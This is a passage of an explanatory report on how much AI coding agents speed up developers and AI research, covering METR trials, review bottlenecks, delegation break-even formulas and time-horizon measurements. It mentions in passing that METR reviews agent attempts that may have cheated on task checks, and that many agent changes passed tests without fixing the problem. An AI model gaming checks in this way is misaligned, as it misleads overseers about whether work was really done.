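A count of completed tasks can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces. Other early trials avoided this by giving everyone the same exercise, such as writing a basic web server, but such exercises are unlike most developers' daily work. To avoid both problems, Becker, Rush and colleagues studied 16 experienced developers doing real work on their own open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years.

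Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

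The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure corrects for that. Since the interval comes close to zero, the trial is strong evidence that AI didn't make these developers much faster, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down substantially.

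### Possible reasons for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to draw firm conclusions about any one explanation.

Several likely causes of the slowdown relate to how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks they could do without looking things up. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working. AI did better on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

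The tools were also unreliable, especially in such large projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and some lost time trying to get a usable answer before doing the work by hand. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing.

The unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when using AI. Developers used AI in only three of the 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed. Other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results.

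It was less clear whether developers were slower with AI because they did more than the task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of estimated work, which is consistent with this. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the rest. Some developers also said they overused AI because they were in a trial, but those who reported using it normally were also slower with it.

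### Perceived and measured speed

The developers took about 19% longer with AI, so they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast.

This mistake helps explain how an optional tool could slow developers down, since those who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have made the work seem faster or made them willing to accept a slower pace.

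Experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers judged the size of tasks fairly well. Their estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged how the time a task took compared with the time it would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw. Survey answers about how much faster AI makes people depend on the same comparison. The developers' estimate of their speed with AI was about 1.5 times the measured speed, but that ratio comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, so it isn't a general correction for surveys.

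### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Ten developers returned from the original trial, and 47 joined from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

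| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it. However, both later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable evidence of how much AI was helping. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people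 less willing to work without AI.

An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. Ten developers have ten tasks each, and every task takes ten hours by hand. AI cuts every task to four hours for two of the developers, who are expert users. For each of the other eight developers, it cuts three tasks to two hours each and the remaining seven tasks to nine hours each.

| Who takes part | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved | Speedup |
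|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, with all their tasks | 1,000 | 632 | 37% | 1.58x |
| The two expert users refuse | 800 | 552 | 31% | 1.45x |
| Half of the other eight also hold back their three best tasks for AI | 680 | 528 | 22% | 1.29x |
| All eight hold back those tasks | 560 | 504 | 10% | 1.11x |

The developers and tasks that would gain most from AI are missing from the trial, and randomizing which submitted tasks get AI doesn't correct for that. METR believes this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI, who probably most resemble staff at AI companies.

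Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while waiting for them. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With an agent it takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer spends 40 minutes of that hour on an unrelated task. Counting the whole hour gives a speedup of 2, while counting only the 20 minutes the developer spent on the original task gives a speedup of 6.

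METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. Based on conversations with participants, it thinks AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Differences between tasks and developers

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's published data to see how much the effect of AI varied. Across all developers, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD estimated a 25% saving for the developer who gained most.

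The gap between 5% and 12% suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much. The evidence is weak, though, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the larger gap it produced and did not calculate margins of error.

TFD also roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25. TFD doesn't present this as a best guess. The assumption may understate the savings on some of the missing tasks, since cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90%, far more than TFD's estimate for any developer in the trial.

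### Trials with fixed tasks

Giving every developer the same task would prevent them from withholding tasks that suit AI. METR listed this among its options for a new design, along with shorter trials and higher pay. It also considered allowing some developers to use AI on all their tasks and others on none. That would reduce withholding, but even more people might refuse to take part.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

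Everyone in the pilot had AI, so nobody had to accept working without it. But the pilot therefore compared only two models, and did not measure how much faster either made people than working by hand. If, for example, Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be by hand, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. METR also counted only active human work, so time spent waiting for a script to finish would not affect the result, although at an AI company it could delay the next experiment.

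*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five evaluators tried to reproduce the results of published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each evaluator attempted ten papers, five with an AI agent and five without. They all used the same template to instruct the agent, so differences in prompting skill don't affect the comparison, but at an AI company that skill is part of what makes the tools useful.

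Developers who finish faster with AI can also end up understanding their code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, because a complete ban on AI would have been hard to enforce. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their games using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did not do much better than the others, even though they started with more complete programs.

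Borg (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. In an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, one group added a feature to a web application with or without AI. New participants then changed the resulting code without AI, and the AI-assisted code was not significantly easier or harder to change. This is compatible with the finding about students, because the students with the agent missed the understanding they would have gained by writing the code, while Borg's second group had not written the code in either case. Researchers who stop writing the code for their own experiments could lose similar understanding, which they need to interpret surprising results.

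### Applying the trials to AI companies

METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run an experiment that accurately measures how much AI speeds up researchers. Developer trials are a partial substitute. Several differences suggest that AI companies gain more from AI than METR's participants did. Code for a one-off experiment is often new, short and not held to the strict standards of a mature open-source project, although a company's training infrastructure may be more like such a project. Only 44% of the developers in the original trial had used Cursor before, while staff at AI companies use agents every day and may have access to unreleased models.

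The effect of task choice on the comparison is less clear. In the original trial, METR asked developers to break up tasks that would take more than two hours, and did not include design discussions or reviews of other people's code. Short, well-defined tasks are easier for AI, but also for an expert working by hand. Research tasks can be much longer and vaguer. An engineer who supervises several agents may also finish many more tasks in a week even if each one takes as long as before, and a trial that times each task from start to finish would miss that gain.

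Finishing tasks sooner does not necessarily produce more useful work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. They did not randomize adoption, but they followed work beyond the coding stage. After companies adopted agents, the amount of code rose by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They attribute the gap between code and finished work to a bottleneck in code review.

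Taken at face value, METR's follow-up implies a small AI R&D progress multiplier. Suppose that tasks like those in the trial took up half of a researcher's week before AI, and that the elasticity of substitution σ between them and the other half is 0.5. The returning developers' speedup of 1.22 then gives a researcher uplift of 1.10. With Greenblatt's exponents and unchanged compute, algorithmic progress is about 5% faster. At the top of the confidence interval, a speedup of 1.61, it is 13% faster. If the true speedup were 3 once the developers and tasks missing from the trial were included, algorithmic progress would be 30% faster.

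## Review, debugging and verification time

A coding agent can write in minutes what would take a person hours. But the person still has to tell the agent what to do, check the result and deal with any mistakes, and the time saved depends on how long this takes.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task would take a person H hours by hand. The human time she can expect to spend on it with AI is

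T = s + r + p × R

Here s is the time she spends specifying the task, r is the time she spends reviewing the result, p is the chance that the result isn't good enough, and R is the time it takes to repair or redo it. Delegation saves time if T is less than H, so the break-even failure rate is

p = (H − s − r) / R

For example, a researcher might have a task that would take her four hours by hand. If she gives it to an agent, she spends 20 minutes on instructions and 40 minutes on review. If the agent has failed, she throws its work away and does the task herself. At a failure rate of 25%, she can expect to spend 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 hours, so she is twice as fast. She breaks even at 75%, and at 80% she can expect to spend 4.2 hours, slightly more than by hand.

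Failure wastes less time if she can repair the agent's work. If a repair takes an hour and a half, her expected time at an 80% failure rate is 2.2 hours, and the agent is worth using even though it usually fails. But if a task would take her half an hour, and specifying and reviewing it also take half an hour, even an agent that never fails saves no time. This may be one reason AI slowed the developers in METR's study most on tasks they already knew well.

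If the researcher counted only the 20 minutes of instructions, she would report a speedup of 12 instead of 2. Suppose such tasks took up half her week before AI, and the elasticity of substitution between them and the rest of her work is σ = 0.5. With Greenblatt's exponents and unchanged compute, the reported speedup of 12 would make algorithmic progress 62% faster, while the actual speedup of 2 makes it 19% faster.

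### Waiting time and attention

The formula leaves out the time the agent spends working. Suppose each run takes an hour and the failure rate is 25%. If the researcher waits during the run, the task takes three hours and her speedup is only 1.3. If she works on another agent's task in the meantime, she loses no time to waiting, and each task again takes two hours of her attention.

Two agents are enough to keep her busy. With ten, finished work would pile up, and she would still complete only four tasks in an eight-hour day. If she also needs ten minutes per task to remember where she was after switching, her speedup falls from 2 to 1.85. To go much faster, she needs agents that fail less often or produce work that is easier to check. Halving both the failure rate and the review time would raise her speedup to 3.4.

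Demirer and colleagues include the same limit in their model of software production. When an agent does the work at some stage, its useful output is the smaller of the amount it generates and the amount the developer has time to review.

### Where developers' time went

In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds and analyzed 84 hours of them. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more than when they worked without AI.

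Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119. About 9% of that time, or 11 minutes, would go to review, and about 4%, or 5 minutes, to waiting. Without either, the task would still take about 104 minutes, so review and waiting explain much of the slowdown but not all. The 9% probably leaves out some checking, because testing and debugging were labeled separately.

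Developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify the code they kept, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the code and wrote his own, so he spent time on instructions and review in addition to the full time of doing the task by hand.

After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not count the colleague's time. A company has to pay for that time too, and a developer can easily forget it when estimating her own speedup.

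### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can replace some human checking, but code that passes them may still need repair. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff examined 15 attempts by hand and found none that the project could have used unchanged. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not correctly do what the task asked.

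METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers averaged 1.3 hours per task. Every attempt needed repair, so p is 1 and R is 42 minutes. Delegation would therefore save time only if instructions and review together took less than about 36 minutes. These estimates are very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' own developers.

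For a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

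Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR measured models against that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the original problem or broke other code.

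The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate for late-2026 models is probably lower. Style problems also matter less in one-off research scripts, but researchers can't ignore code that does the wrong thing.

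### Review queues and defects

Company records show what happens when many developers send more code to the same reviewers. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, compared teams with low and high AI adoption in 2025 and again in 2026. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* summarizes the first comparison, which covered more than 10,000 developers. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) presents the second, which covered 22,000. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* gives more detail on the review queues.

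| Change with high AI adoption | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +21% | +34% |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +442% |
| Bugs | +9% | +54% |

The 2026 records also show more than three times as many production incidents per pull request and a 31% rise in pull requests that teams merged without review. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that code churn, a common measure of rework, rose by 861%.

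Time in review includes the time a change spends waiting for someone to open it, so it can rise much faster than reviewers' workload when they are almost fully occupied. In the standard model of a queue, raising a reviewer's workload from 80% to 96% of capacity makes the average change take five times as long to get through, although the reviewer does only a fifth more work. The rise in bugs is partly due to the rise in output. If both figures are per developer, bugs per completed task rose by about 15% in the 2026 comparison. Faros did not assign AI tools at random, so heavy adopters may differ in other ways. The company also sells products to manage the problems it describes.

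Developers may not notice these costs, because much of the extra work falls on their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 survey by the research program DORA in which most developers felt AI had made them more productive. Their review times rose steeply over the same period, according to Faros's records.

### From lines of code to releases

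Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised GitHub developers' code output far more than their releases, and they also measured the stages in between. The table shows each kind of tool's additional effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of developers' earlier output. Interactive agents work while the developer watches and corrects them. Autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request, and their column counts only the agents' own output.

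| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

Autocomplete helps only with writing code, and most of its effect is gone by the next stage. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to this column and estimate that, at each stage, 1% more input from the previous stage raises output by about 0.75%, at least for small changes. With that value and their σ of 0.25, an unlimited supply of code would multiply the number of files by only (1 − 0.75)^(−1/3), or 1.59. Releases, four stages later, would rise by about 9%.

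Interactive agents have already passed both limits, with 187% more files and 20% more releases. In this model, that is possible only if the agents also help with later stages, such as fitting changes together and preparing them for review. The bottleneck can therefore move as agents take over more of the process, and an estimate based on autocomplete may understate the gains from newer tools.

The averages may also overstate the gains at AI companies, whose engineers probably resemble the most active developers more than the least active. Interactive agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active quarter. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose sharply in 2025 and early 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

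Researchers can skip the release stage, but someone still has to check that the experiment tested the right thing and interpret the result.

### Automated review at Anthropic

Anthropic has described the same bottleneck in its own work. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. Human review was still a bottleneck when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* later that year.

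The company responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. A team of agents looks for bugs in each pull request, checks the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. People still decide whether to approve each change.

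These numbers are good evidence that review became more thorough, but they don't show that it took people less time. On pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, the agents found problems 84% of the time and raised an average of 7.5 issues, each of which someone has to fix or dismiss. Human review time falls only if people trust the agents enough to read less of the code themselves, or if other agents deal with the comments first.

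Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on past changes. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have been a real improvement on human review alone. But the test covered only bugs that had caused a visible incident.

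AI can also make repairs faster. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Many of the company's staff also believe that Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, was about as good by mid-2026. Each of these gains lowers p or R in the break-even formula.

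### Errors that stay hidden

A faulty experiment can finish normally and produce a believable number, which makes the fault harder to notice than a crashed training job. For example, an agent might accidentally include some test questions in the training data. The new method would then get a higher score, and the team could spend the next week building on an improvement that doesn't exist.

To include such errors, let m be the share of failures that the reviewer misses and D the time each one wastes later. The expected time becomes

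T = s + r + p × [(1 − m) × R + m × D]

In the earlier example of a four-hour task with a 25% failure rate, the researcher's expected time rises from 2 hours to 3.8 if she misses a fifth of the failures and each missed failure wastes 40 hours. This removes nearly all of the saving. If an automated reviewer then catches a third of the failures she misses, her expected time falls to 3.2 hours.

People also make hidden errors when they work by hand, so only the difference between the AI and human error rates counts against AI. If AI-written experiments are as reliable as human ones, the time later lost to errors is no reason to avoid delegating. The comparison gets worse for AI if researchers read its code less carefully than they would have thought about their own.

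Tests and formal proofs can remove some of these errors with little human effort, especially when AI writes them. A formal proof lets a computer confirm that a program meets a written specification, so people can check the specification instead of reading every line of code. A proof could establish that no benchmark question ever enters the training data, but not that the team chose a fair baseline or that the benchmark measures the ability they care about. Ordinary tests are similarly limited because they need a known right answer, and researchers run experiments to find out something they don't know.

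Easy checking also helps only if people use it. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) used AI agents to check 4,800 proofs from research papers, written in the usual way for human readers. Errors were no less common in 2025 than in earlier years, and if anything more common. Some were algebra slips that AI could easily have caught. Brand suggests that many authors were not yet checking their proofs with AI. This explanation applies less to AI companies, since Anthropic runs its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request.

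The most direct way to check an experiment is to repeat it, preferably with independently written code, but that takes compute. If a company used a tenth of its experiment compute to repeat earlier results, algorithmic progress would be about 5% slower under Greenblatt's exponents, before counting the benefit of avoiding mistakes. Companies already do some of this checking when they retry promising ideas at a larger scale, which will often expose a bug that made a bad idea look good. A bug that makes a good idea look bad is harder to find, because the team drops the idea and has no reason to run the experiment again.

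## From task length to the share of research that can be delegated

The break-even formula requires a failure rate, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR measures this with the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take to do the work. A company that knows how its research hours split between short and long tasks can use the horizon to estimate its delegable share, the fraction of research work that it can hand to AI with a net saving after checking and repair.

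### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience but start each task with little background on it, like a new hire or a freelancer. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so one very slow person doesn't distort it much. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and estimates the length instead.

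An agent then attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and people review any attempt in which the agent may have cheated. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore four hours.

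The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can be much more or less likely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

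### The trend, and where the tasks run out

Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, at first doubling about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In mid-2026, Anthropic put it at roughly four months. In March 2024, its Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks, and a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half.

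The next models came close to the limit of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, and by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

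METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The set contains few very long tasks, and people have often guessed their lengths instead of timing them. When a model passes nearly every task, the results also give little information about where it would start failing. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of tests that METR published in November 2026, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

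The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short.

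A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 may have come from crossing this easy stretch, but the later growth from five hours to 16 can't be explained that way.

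Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project relied on this trend in *AI 2027* and called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasting research speed also requires converting the length of task an agent can complete into the amount of work it can take over.

### From a horizon to a delegable share

The conversion starts with how work hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths. Suppose a research team did 100 hours of work before AI, on tasks that took from half an hour to 64 hours each, and most of those hours went to tasks of two to 16 hours. These figures are invented, because no company has published this distribution.

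The next input is the chance of success at each task length, which comes from the curve with k = 1. The example compares a 16-hour horizon with a 32-hour one.

Then the team has to decide how reliable an agent must be. Suppose instructions and review take half an hour plus an eighth of the time the task would take by hand. That is one hour for a four-hour task, as in the earlier break-even example. Suppose also that reviewers catch four-fifths of failures and redo those tasks by hand, while each failure they miss wastes ten times the length of the task. An average failure then costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the length of the task. If c is the time for instructions and review as a fraction of the task's length, delegation saves time when

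p > 1 − (1 − c) / 2.8

Finally, the hours saved in each row are that row's hours multiplied by 1 − c − 2.8 × (1 − p), or zero if the team is better off doing the work by hand.

| Length by hand | Hours of research | Success, 16-hour horizon | Success, 32-hour horizon | Success needed | Hours saved, 16-hour horizon | Hours saved, 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ hour | 5 | 97% | 98% | Never saves time | 0 | 0 |
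| 1 hour | 10 | 94% | 97% | 87% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 89% | 94% | 78% | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 80% | 89% | 73% | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 67% | 80% | 71% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 16 hours | 15 | 50% | 67% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 32 hours | 10 | 33% | 50% | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 64 hours | 5 | 20% | 33% | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | – | – | – | 10.6 | 23.6 |

With a horizon of 16 hours, the team should delegate tasks of one, two and four hours, which make up 45% of its work. With a horizon of 32 hours, it should also delegate eight-hour tasks, raising the delegable share to 65%. The next doubling would add only 15 percentage points, because the team spends fewer hours on 16-hour tasks than on eight-hour tasks. At a company where most hours go into month-long projects, the first few doublings would add much less.

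At the longer horizon, the team saves more than twice as many hours, although the delegable share rises by less than half. Eight of the 13 additional hours come from tasks the team was already delegating, which now fail less often. If the team keeps doing the same mix of work, its speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.31. If compute is also unchanged, Greenblatt's exponents imply that algorithmic progress is 6% faster at the shorter horizon and 16% faster at the longer one.

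These results depend heavily on the time lost to hidden errors. If reviewers caught every failure, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would save time on everything except the half-hour tasks. The delegable share would be 95% and the team would save 39 hours, far more than it would gain from doubling the horizon. ErnestScribbler's possible error of a factor of 2.3 also affects the results. Halving the 16-hour horizon would put the delegable share at 25%, while doubling it would put the share at 65%.

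### Success on real research work

Company records show more directly how often agents succeed at research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

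A rough calculation puts these rates on the same scale as METR's horizon. If k is 1 and typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), both March rates imply a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October rates imply 2.4 and 3 hours. The horizon on delegated work would have roughly tripled in seven months, doubling every four to five months. That is close to the pace of METR's benchmark, but the horizon itself is far below 16 hours.

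The gap is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September, 133 times its estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models on both scales gives a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the benchmark would predict.

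Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements. The ratios could be wrong if the index doesn't track performance on METR's longer tasks well. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks at work may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent for an improvement that no one could achieve, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks.

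Length is only part of what makes a task hard. With k = 1, doubling task length should lower OpenAI's October success rate from 46% to about 30%, but the rate falls only to 35%. The kind of work also matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but, as Udinmwen also reports, failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which serves models to users. A single curve for all research would overestimate how much inference coding can be delegated and underestimate how much training-run checking can be.

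### What human help adds

Requiring agents to succeed unaided is too strict a standard for delegation, because a short correction from a researcher can let an agent finish a task it would otherwise fail. In its September account, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one intervention.

Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours by hand, while delegating it to an agent takes her 1.25 hours of instruction and review. The agent succeeds alone 35% of the time and succeeds after half an hour of help another 40% of the time. If she catches every failure and redoes it by hand, she can expect to spend 2.95 hours, making her about twice as fast. If she never helped the agent, she would spend 5.15 hours and be only about 1.2 times as fast. The number of interventions is therefore of little use for estimating the speedup unless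 a company also reports how long they take.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like.

| Source | Tasks | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A fixed set with clear goals | Passing a check without human help | 50% at a length of at least 16 hours |
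| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated research tasks of two to four human hours | Finishing without human help | 46% |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | Delegated research tasks of four to eight human hours | An AI classifier finds success, with or without human help | Over half of successes needed help |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The most open-ended coding sessions | A Claude model finds clear success without corrections | 76% |

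The table doesn't show that Claude is better at open-ended research than OpenAI's agents are at two-hour tasks. Anthropic sorts its sessions by how open-ended they are, and an open-ended problem can take 20 minutes or several days. The two companies also have different users, projects and standards of success. OpenAI's intervention figure covers only successful tasks, so it can't be subtracted from a success rate that includes failures.

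None of these company rates should go in the conversion table unless the company reports success rates for each length and kind of task, along with the time people spent on instructions, help, review and repair.

### Clean tasks and messy work

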